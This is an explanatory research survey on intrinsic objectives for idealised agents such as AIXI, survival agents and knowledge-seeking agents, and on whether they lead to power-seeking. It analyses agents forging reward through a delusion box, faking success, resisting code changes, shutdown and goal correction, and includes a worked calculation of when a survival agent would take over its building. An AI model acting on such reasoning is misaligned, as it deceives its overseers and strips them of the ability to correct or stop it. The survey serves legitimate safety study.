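# Empowerment, curiosity and survival as objectives for artificial agents, and whether they amount to power-seeking

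## Agents that are given no outside task

An artificial agent is a program that acts on its surroundings, observes what follows and acts again. Most agents are given a task from outside. A chess program, for example, gains a point for a win, and a warehouse robot gains reward when the parcel reaches the right shelf. Researchers have also designed agents with no such task. Their reward is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it from its own beliefs, predictions or options. One such agent earns reward by keeping its own code intact, and another by learning how its world works. Others earn it by finding shorter descriptions of what they have seen, or by keeping many future options open.

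An agent that follows one of these objectives might seek control, even though none of them includes money, weapons or influence over people. For example, an agent rewarded only for staying intact has a reason to disable its off switch, and one rewarded only for learning has a reason to acquire more laboratories. An assessment of each design should determine whether its objective rewards control over the world by definition, only as a means to something else, or not at all.

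### Histories, utilities and horizons

The standard theory splits everything into an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of actions and observations so far is called the history.

A utility function gives a number to each history. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that it applies to histories rather than states of the world because the agent usually sees only part of the world and has to infer the rest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment sends a numerical reward with each observation, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. But utility can be any quantity calculated from the history, including how much the agent learned from the last observation.

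Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines an agent by its utility function, its prior beliefs about the environment, its possible actions and observations, and a horizon function, which sets the weight given to utility at each future step. To choose an action, the agent considers every observation that might follow each option, weights each observation by its probability, and assumes it will make the best choice at every later step up to the horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total utility. The paper's reward-driven agent gives equal weight to the next *m* steps and ignores everything later. The goal-seeking agent halves the weight at each step, so it prefers to reach its goal sooner.

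Some such limit is necessary. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. The reward is 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*, so pressing at step 10 yields 0.9 and pressing at step 100 yields 0.99. If the agent does not discount the future, waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best plan, and an agent that kept waiting would receive nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. They prove that a best plan exists for every such function.

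### AIXI, the ideal case

A universal agent is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and plans optimally. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the version that maximises reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

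The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment, and *U* is a universal computer that can run any of them. The last sum includes only programs that would produce everything AIXI has seen so far and the possible future it is evaluating. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight, which favors simple explanations. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step *k* to the end of the agent's life at step *m*. The alternating sums and maximums are the planning procedure described above, which averages over what the environment might do and chooses the agent's best action.

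No computer can run AIXI. With a finite lifetime it is what Hutter calls limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess at the right action until the guess stopped changing, but there would be no general way to know when that had happened. By 2012 one approximation had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that practical algorithms that scale are still elusive, and they doubt that this theory is the main driver of modern AI.

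AIXI is still worth studying because it separates what an objective rewards from how well a particular program pursues it. The article *unbounded analysis* makes this case with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly by searching every legal line of play, given far more computing power than anyone could build. Deep Blue used many new ideas to beat the world champion 47 years later, but Shannon had already defined the problem. AIXI did something similar for objectives. Its specification is complete, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that the designer had meant something else.

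One weakness of this method is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes in the reasoning go unnoticed longer than they would in an experiment. Another is that AIXI considers only computable environments. Since AIXI itself is incomputable, none of those environments contains it, and it cannot represent the possibility that it might destroy itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own hardware. This is a serious gap in a study of survival and power. Ring and Orseau partly close it by placing the agent's code inside the environment, where events can alter or erase it.

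The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions. All of them plan perfectly, so if one hoards resources and another does not, the difference cannot come from intelligence.

### Control as a means and control by definition

Power-seeking is instrumental when an agent gains control because it helps with some other goal, and built-in when the objective itself rewards gaining control. Wyeth and Hutter, drawing on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, attribute the instrumental kind to AIXI. They write that whatever rewards AIXI's creators chose to administer, its drive to maximise them would arguably lead it to seek power, even at the creators' expense. They say this in one sentence, as motivation, and do not prove it. Hutter had already listed "manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward" among the behaviours to think about before letting an AIXI-driven robot loose.

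An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how survival can look like an agent's goal when it is only a means to reward. An agent has two actions. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the agent's life before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 in total and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Its utility function counts only rewards, though an observer might conclude that it values its life. If the reward for action 1 is cut to 1/2, always choosing it is worth 1/2, while always choosing action 2 is still worth 2/3, so the agent takes the risk. An agent with utility only for staying alive would choose action 1 whatever the rewards.

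One way to tell whether an agent seeks control for its own sake or as a means to something else is to change the circumstances so that control serves no other goal and see whether the agent still seeks it. Watching the agent in a single setting is not enough, because agents with different objectives can behave the same way there. For example, Ring and Orseau analyse a reward-driven agent that can rewrite its own observations, including the reward signal. It sets its reward to the maximum, and after that it can lose reward only if it loses its code. In the special case they work through, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole objective is survival.

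Curiosity can likewise be a means to reward or an objective in itself. AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to raise its later reward, and Genewein and colleagues note that it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. An agent with a bonus for novelty keeps exploring whether or not the novelty is useful. In 2012, Hutter left open whether AIXI needs an extra reward for curiosity and whether it can learn self-preservation or must have it innately.

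If an agent seeks control only as a means, a designer can try to make control unnecessary or make another means work better. If the objective rewards control directly, the designer has to change the objective. The most obvious candidate for this second group is empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions could shape its own future. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) sums it up as an agent maximising control over its environment.

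### Measuring information with coins

Several intrinsic rewards are amounts of information, which can be measured in bits. Learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits (Scarlett, 2025, *CS5275 Lecture 8*). The logarithm is used so that the information from independent events adds up. A fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, and two heads in a row, which have probability 1/4, give 2 bits.

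**Entropy** is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

$$H(X)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, each head gives only 0.15 bits of information, because heads is expected, and each tail gives 3.3 bits. The coin's entropy is the average over many flips, 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

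Entropy does not distinguish chance from ignorance. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and an agent does not know which. The first flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin's, but it reveals which coin it is, so every later flip has zero entropy. A fair coin continues to produce 1 bit per flip even though there is nothing more to learn about it. Aslanides and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the ignorance and "noise" for the chance. An objective that confuses the two can send an agent to the wrong place.

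**Mutual information** is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The last term is the entropy that remains in *Y*, on average, once *X* is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result, getting it wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. A friend who was wrong half the time would convey nothing, but one who was always wrong would convey the full bit, because the answer could be reversed. When one variable is an agent's action and the other is what happens next, the same quantity measures the agent's influence.

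**Kullback-Leibler divergence**, or relative entropy, measures the cost of believing one distribution *Q* when the truth is another, *P*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Someone who stores the results of the bent coin with a code designed for a fair one wastes 0.53 bits per flip. Using the bent coin's code for a fair coin wastes 0.74, so the divergence depends on direction and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the belief is correct. It also determines how quickly evidence exposes an error. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) argues that the odds of a wrong hypothesis against the right one shrink over *N* observations roughly as 2^(−*ND*), where *D* is the divergence. After twenty flips of the bent coin, the odds that it is fair will typically have fallen by a factor of about 1,600.

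The figure of 0.53 bits appears twice because mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes after an observation and what one believed before it. The friend's report moves the probability of heads from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the divergence is 0.53 bits in both cases.

### A hall with four rooms

In a small invented world, every agent can face the same choice. The agent starts in a hall with four doors. It enters one room, cannot leave, and spends twelve steps there. At each step it presses 0 or 1 and then sees a single bit.

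| Room | What the agent sees | What its presses do | Chance of deletion on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room | A fresh flip of a fair coin at each step | Nothing | 1 in 10 |
| Archive | A three-bit record, repeating | Nothing | 1 in 10 |
| Workshop | The newest bit on a panel that holds the last three presses | Set the panel | 1 in 10 |
| Vault | Always 0 | Nothing | None |

The agent knows these rules before it chooses, but it does not know the record in the archive and gives each of the eight possible records the same probability. Twelve steps are enough to see the record four times. In the workshop, the agent already knows how the panel works, so it has nothing to discover. However, it can always use three presses to put the panel into any of its eight settings.

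The rooms separate benefits that usually come together. A real laboratory would give its owner knowledge, influence and some protection, and an agent might take it over for any of those reasons. In this world, nothing the agent learns or builds in one room is useful in another, and it can change its risk of deletion only by choosing a different door. This removes most of the indirect reasons for seeking control, so the world is a fair test of what an objective rewards directly, though it is a poor guide to how a capable agent would behave elsewhere.

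Deletion, if it happens, erases the agent's code at the door, before the first press, so the agent gets none of its twelve steps.

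## The agent that only wants to survive

The survival agent comes from Ring and Orseau's study of how ideal agents might cheat. They asked what such an agent would do if it could tamper with its own observations, and then what it would do if the world could tamper with its code. The answers are connected, because once an agent can give itself perfect reward, the only remaining threat to that reward is a change to its code.

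### The delusion box

A delusion box is any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. A robot that tapes a photograph over its camera has a crude delusion box, and so does a program that can edit the file containing its score.

In the formal model, the box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends out an action and a program for the box. The environment responds to the action with an observation, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the result. The first program passes observations through unchanged until the agent replaces it.

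A reward-driven agent has an obvious use for the box, since its reward is part of the observation. It can have the box report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. But it may not be certain that it has a box, so Ring and Orseau work out how confident it needs to be. Let *P* be the probability that the box exists and *r* the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. If it makes no attempt, it gets *r* if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not. The agent will certainly use the box once the worst case for using it beats the best case for leaving it alone:

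$$P > P\,r+(1-P)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

For *r* = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It falls to 0.53 for an agent that is doing badly, with *r* = 0.1, and rises to 0.91 for one that is doing well, with *r* = 0.9. The true threshold may be much lower, because the derivation makes the most pessimistic assumption about worlds without a box. If a wasted program does not reduce what the agent earns in those worlds, any probability above zero is enough.

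A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps of real work, but faking the observations that signify success takes only three. If faking works with probability *P*, it is worth at least *P* × 2⁻³, while the real work is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will fake success if *P* is above 1/128.

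A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly log₂(1/*p*) mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability *p*. A full description of a complicated world might have a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which means about 1,000 mistakes. The hypothesis that there is a delusion box covers many possible worlds, so its prior probability is higher. If it were 2⁻²⁰, the agent would be convinced that the box exists after about 20 mistakes, long before it understood the world. It would then make the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

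Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. The reward agent can use it to forge its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world. But the goal-seeker and the predictor have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the arguments for self-delusion are not complete proofs and that they apply to agents whose utility depends only on observations. He proposed calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world. In his first example, the world consists of three bits that change by a fixed rule, except that one has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent sees two of the bits and gets utility for matching the third. If it used the box to replace the two visible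 bits, it would gradually lose track of the hidden one, so it leaves the box alone. The example depends on this randomness because, as Hibbard points out, an agent with an accurate model of a perfectly predictable world would gain nothing by continuing to look at it. He supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

Nothing can harm these agents until the second half of the paper, when Ring and Orseau move the agents' code into the environment. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. At each step, the agent now also proposes its code for the next step, but the environment determines what that code will be.

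The survival agent's utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward agent, it weights the next *m* steps equally. The box can change what the agent sees of the world but not its code, so using the box is no easy way to gain utility and might be dangerous. Ring and Orseau expect the agent not to use it, except in an unusual environment that damages agents for not doing so.

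A survival agent benefits from knowing what could damage it, yet in some environments it stops exploring. In Ring and Orseau's example, the agent can choose between action 1, which is harmless, and action 0, which erases its code for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this rule probable enough, it never tries action 0 again, because it would probably lose a step of utility. If the rule then changed so that action 0 gave permanent protection, the agent would never find out.

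Ring and Orseau then give the reward agent both a delusion box and code that the world can rewrite, and argue that its best behavior is identical to the survival agent's. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent has a working delusion box.
- It already knows exactly how its environment behaves, so it has nothing to learn.
- Its code can be only the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
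- The observation has room for the true reward next to the forged one, so the agent loses no information by deceiving itself.
- Both agents give equal weight to the same future steps.

The agent has the box report a reward of 1 as long as the original code is in place. If the environment installs the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, as is the survival agent's utility. Two optimal agents with the same utility, horizon and knowledge make the same choices.

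The argument depends heavily on the simpleton. Suppose the environment could also install another program that kept the box's reward at 1. The reward agent would have no reason to prevent this, but the survival agent would resist it as much as erasure. So the reward agent protects its code only because, in this setting, no other code would keep the reward coming.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. For a reward agent that still has to learn about its world, they say only that it is reasonable to expect similar behavior.

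Their conclusion that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also become mere survival agents has less support. They suggest that a goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box. But it is rewarded only once for reaching its goal, so it has no reason to go on surviving once it has used the box to fake success. The predictor has to look at the world to avoid danger, and each look may lead to a prediction error, so it might prefer a shorter life with the box switched on.

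### An offer that only a survival agent always refuses

A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), studies a milder case in which the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, so any damage is the agent's own doing. It introduces the simpleton gambit to test whether an agent would harm itself. *Simpleton Gambit*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the gambit as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

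Suppose an agent cares about the next ten steps and expects a reward of 0.5 at each. Someone offers it a reward of 1 at every step if it turns itself into a simpleton. A reward agent accepts, because 10 is more than 5. A survival agent refuses, however large the reward, because its code would no longer be the original and its utility would be 0 at all ten steps. But a reward agent with a delusion box can already count on a total of 10, so it gains nothing from the offer. The test therefore distinguishes the two agents only when there is no box.

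A reward agent that misunderstands the offer and accepts it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it, as noted on LessWrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, credits Orseau and Ring, among others, with showing that an agent can avoid harming itself if it modifies itself directly and can predict how the changes will affect its behavior.

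An agent might also become a survival agent by editing its own goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They call an agent "hedonistic" if it judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Such an agent makes the replacement and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, they write, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and could be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, a very simple survival agent. In a milder case, it does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

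An agent provably avoids replacing its utility function if it predicts the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its present utility function. A chess program of this kind would foresee that its later self would stop trying to win. But the same reasoning would lead it to resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to correct that goal.

### Death as missing probability

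Whether an agent tries to avoid its own destruction depends on the value it assigns to the time afterwards. AIXI cannot represent the destruction of the hardware it runs on, but it can predict the loss of its body. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that even in the standard theory, a robot's sensors and limbs are part of the environment. The agent can therefore predict that a falling anvil would destroy them and that it would then receive no information or reward.

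AIXI's mathematics also contains something that looks like death, though it wasn't designed to. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible environments stop producing output, and no general method can find and remove them all, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign 0.6 to seeing a 0 and 0.3 to seeing a 1, which leaves 0.1 missing.

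Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would receive no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that a reward maximiser behaves as if the missing probability were its chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever.

Because this zero is fixed, the choice of reward scale can determine whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Suppose an agent can either carry on, with a reward of 0.4 at each step, or take an action that is certain to kill it. It carries on, because 0.4 is better than 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.6 per step and death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the fatal action. If its model had no missing probability, the same subtraction would lower every outcome equally and leave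 its choices unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive expected reward. They also prove that it seeks certain death whenever it can if rewards are always negative.

This form of self-preservation is weaker than the survival agent's. The agent in Wyeth and Hutter's two-action example refuses a 50% risk of death at each step, but it would accept that risk if the safe action gave half as much reward. A survival agent would never take such a risk for more reward.

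Agents that have to learn how dangerous their world is face another difficulty because they cannot observe their own death. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. If it is still alive after 20 steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous world falls from 50% to 11%. This happens to every survivor, even in a dangerous world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe. A survival agent that learned this way would gradually lose its reason to seek protection from a danger it had long survived. Ring and Orseau's two-action example avoids the problem because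 the erasure lasts only one step and the agent has a record of it afterwards.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. The agent would always have a reason to destroy itself, and would do so once it became capable enough, before it could become a threat. Designers would not have to specify or enforce a prohibition, which a clever agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

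These results assume that missing probability means death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They think it equally natural to read the missing 0.1 as complete ignorance about what comes next. One rule for acting under such ignorance is to assume the worst, though they add that ignorance does not by itself justify this. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, an agent that follows the rule behaves as before. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is a reward of −1 forever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek the missing probability. The self-preservation result therefore holds under both readings, but the suicide result holds only if missing probability is read as death.

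### How much control survival calls for

A survival agent's utility is 1 whether it has fought off a hundred attackers or has never been threatened, so the objective itself does not reward control over the world. Control helps the agent only by reducing the chance that something will change its code.

Orseau told MIRI that future AI systems would probably face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them. The agent's own designers are also a threat, because the definition does not distinguish damage from improvement. An upgrade that doubled the agent's speed would reduce its utility to 0, just as deletion would. For the same reason, a survival agent would not improve its own code, which limits how capable it can become. It could still build other machines to guard itself.

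On a real computer, switching the agent off can leave its code unchanged on the disk, so its utility would still be 1 under the definition as written. The agent would object to being switched off only because it could not defend its code while off. If it could trust someone to keep the disk safe, it might not object at all.

Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for a goal-seeking agent to reach safety, and a survival agent could use the same methods. Hiding requires little power over others, but eliminating threats could require a lot. The agent's choice depends on the risks it faces, including those created by the attempt itself.

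For example, suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its code at each step and cares about the next 1,000 steps. It can expect its code to be intact for about 952 of them. Taking over the building that houses it would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 per step and raise the expected number to 995, but if the attempt failed, the agent would be deleted immediately. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 4%, so the agent might well not try. Now suppose that only the horizon changes, and the agent cares about the next 100,000 steps. It can expect about 10,000 intact steps without the takeover and 63,000 with it, so the attempt is worthwhile even if the chance of failure is as high as 84%.

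In the hall with four rooms, the survival agent enters the vault, which offers 12 expected intact steps. The noise room, the archive and the workshop each offer 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 because of the risk at the door. The agent will learn nothing in the vault and its presses will have no effect, but neither matters to its utility. If the vault were the only room with a dangerous door, the agent would be indifferent among the other three, even though it could control the panel in the workshop.

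A reward agent with a delusion box would also choose the vault, where it could give itself a reward of 1 for all twelve steps. An agent that received a reward of −1 at every step, and 0 after death, would instead choose one of the other rooms, where it might be deleted, because its expected total reward would be −10.8 there and −12 in the vault.

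## The agent that only wants to know its world

Of the four agents Ring and Orseau compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using a delusion box, and they concluded that it may be the best suited to general AI. Its utility is how much it learns about which environment it is in, so it has no reward signal to forge. But the first version of the design could not distinguish knowledge from noise, which led to a second version.

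### Seeking improbable observations

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that, unlike AIXI, needs no teacher. Its only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. It weights possible environments as AIXI does, and its probability for an observation *e* is the weighted average of what they predict:

$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

Here ν is a possible environment, *w* is the agent's present belief in it, and ν(*e*) is the probability of *e* if ν is the true one. The agent tries to bring about histories to which ξ gives a low probability. Aslanides and colleagues write its utility in two forms, one with a logarithm and one without:

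$$u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2\xi(h)\qquad\qquad u_{\text{Square}}(h)=-\xi(h)$$

The Shannon form is the surprise of the history *h*, in bits.

This works well if the world is deterministic. Each possible environment then predicts one observation, so the agent can be unsure what it will see only if its hypotheses predict different observations, and the result will rule some of them out. Suppose four environments are equally likely. For one action, three of them predict a 0 and the other predicts a 1, so the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. For another action, two predict a 0 and two predict a 1, so the expected surprise is 1 bit. The agent takes the second action, as a good player of twenty questions would. Orseau proves that, for a certain class of horizon functions, this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the value of its behavior approaches the best possible from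 whatever situation it has reached.

The same utility works badly in a noisy world. Orseau told MIRI that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, which is why it is now usually called an entropy-seeking agent. In the hall with four rooms, it accepts a 10% risk of deletion to watch coin flips in the noise room, though it learns nothing from them. Twelve flips have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, so the agent gets 12 bits of surprise there. It would get only 3 in the archive, because there are eight possible records and every bit is predictable after the first three. The risk of deletion reduces these figures to 10.8 and 2.7, and the safe vault offers nothing.

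An agent using the Square form also prefers the noise room, where the history has a probability of 1/4,096 instead of 1/8. Its utility always lies between −1 and 0, so it could prefer to be deleted, for the same reason as Martin and colleagues' agents with negative rewards. Adding 1 to every utility would remove that reason.

Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a case in which the entropy-seeking agent fails to seek knowledge even without noise, because its hypotheses contain missing probability. If every hypothesis gives an observation a low probability, that observation is attractive to the agent even though it cannot help the agent choose between the hypotheses.

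### Rewarding only what the agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. They called their agent KL-KSA, short for Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. In the notation of Aslanides and colleagues, its utility at each step is

$$u_{\text{KL}}=\text{Ent}(w_{\text{before}})-\text{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

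where Ent(*w*) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. If an observation leaves those beliefs unchanged, it is worth nothing, however improbable it was.

The agent in the hall already knows that the coin in the noise room is fair, so twelve flips don't change its beliefs. Reading the record in the archive narrows eight equally likely possibilities to one, a gain of 3 bits.

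| Room | Expected surprise (bits) | Due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Archive | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Workshop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vault | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KL-KSA therefore chooses the archive, where its expected information gain is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. As in the table, expected surprise is always the sum of noise and information gain. The entropy-seeking agent maximises this sum, whereas KL-KSA maximises only the information gain.

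Most real observations mix information with noise. Suppose an agent knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and considers every bias equally likely. The first flip has 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.28 bits is information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next flip still has 1 bit of surprise but only 0.007 bits of information. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, calculate that the expected information gain in a case like this falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials. The entropy-seeking agent would keep flipping such a coin indefinitely, but KL-KSA soon switches to actions that give it more information.

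A single observation can also leave the agent less certain. If it is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and an observation lowers this to 50%, the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.53 bits and its utility for that step is negative. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) defines information gain as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and here is 0.74 bits. The two measures have the same expected value under the agent's beliefs, so an agent that plans by expected utility makes the same choices with either.

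### What the agent provably learns

Orseau and colleagues designed KL-KSA for any countable set of possible environments, noisy or not, and any prior over them. The true environment has to be in the set, because an agent that gives it a probability of zero can never come to believe in it. They are most interested in the set of all computable noisy environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's, which favors simple environments, as AIXI's prior does.

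KL-KSA provably learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Reward-maximizing agents have no such guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step and then gives 1 at every step after it. The agent begins by assigning a 50% chance that action 1 will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing action 1 once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.5 for never testing it. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to action 0. If action 1 began to give rewards at step 200, the agent would never find out. KL-KSA would keep taking action 1, because it can learn nothing from action 0.

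KL-KSA learns about everything because it values only information, and it expects to gain information from any action it does not understand. It stops favoring an action only when little remains to be learned from it. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper shows that, for any plan of a fixed length, the square of the error in the agent's predicted probabilities is at most the expected information gain divided by the probability the agent gives to the true environment. If the agent gives the true environment a probability of 1% and expects to gain only 0.0001 bits from a plan, its predicted probabilities for that plan are wrong by at most 0.1.

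Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent does not count noise as information, but in practice an agent has to find out what is noise. Suppose it is 90% sure that the noise room is random and thinks there is a 10% chance that the display repeats an unknown three-bit record. It could learn at most 0.47 bits about which of these is true, and on average another 0.3 bits about the record. So it values the room at no more than 0.77 bits, far less than it values the archive. Orseau told MIRI that he expected the new agent to move from one source of information to another and come back later, and not to be "a monomaniac agent".

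Their third result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explains this by contrasting it with an agent whose goal is to predict all its possible futures. That agent might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions there would be perfect. KL-KSA gives such a trap no value because it would learn nothing there.

This is weaker than caution, because it only makes the agent leave dangerous experiments until last. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to an inescapable trap or to a new three-bit archive. By opening it, the agent gains 1 bit from learning which it is and has an even chance of 3 more, for an expected gain of 2.5 bits. If the agent also has 4 bits to collect elsewhere, and time for both, it collects those first and then opens the door. Once it has learned everything else, it has no other information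 to lose, so it will carry out a dangerous experiment for any expected gain above zero.

### Tests in small mazes

Aslanides and colleagues built working approximations of these agents in 2017 and ran them in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and could see only whether each neighboring tile was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per move, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. They scored the knowledge-seekers by the share of the maze they had explored.

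The results depended on what the agents were uncertain about. In one version, each agent knew the map but not the dispenser's location, which left 100 hypotheses, or at most 6.6 bits to learn. Once it found the dispenser, it had learned everything. The two entropy-seeking agents stayed there, because the dispenser's random output was the only thing they still couldn't predict. KL-KSA had no preference among its remaining options and wandered at random, which made it a slightly better explorer.

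In the other version, an agent held a separate belief about the contents of each tile. All three knowledge-seekers did better because they had more to learn, and KL-KSA did considerably better than the other two. In one run it came across the dispenser by about step 36 and ignored it. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still refining its estimates for tiles it had already visited. The AIXI approximation that Aslanides and colleagues tested in the same kind of maze effectively stopped exploring at around step 150.

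The researchers also describe a tile that emits random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything else an agent expects to see. The entropy-seeking agents become fixated on it. The Shannon agent posed another problem because its utility has no upper limit and the planning method needs one, so the researchers had to pick a value arbitrarily.

These experiments confirm in a running program that seeking surprise differs from seeking information. They provide little evidence about safety, because the mazes contained no people, nothing that could rewrite an agent's code, and no machinery for an agent to take over.

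### Why the agent cannot fake knowledge

Orseau told MIRI that a knowledge-seeking agent refuses the delusion box because knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that puts something into its own observations already knows what it put there, so it learns nothing from seeing it.

In the archive example, the agent gains 3 bits with the box switched off. If it programs the box to output only zeros, it gains none. If it programs the box to flip every bit, it still gains 3, because it can flip them back. No program can raise the total above 3, because processing an observation can destroy information about its source but cannot add any. The agent may want to spend a few steps finding out how the box works, but after that it can do no better than a setting that leaves its observations unchanged.

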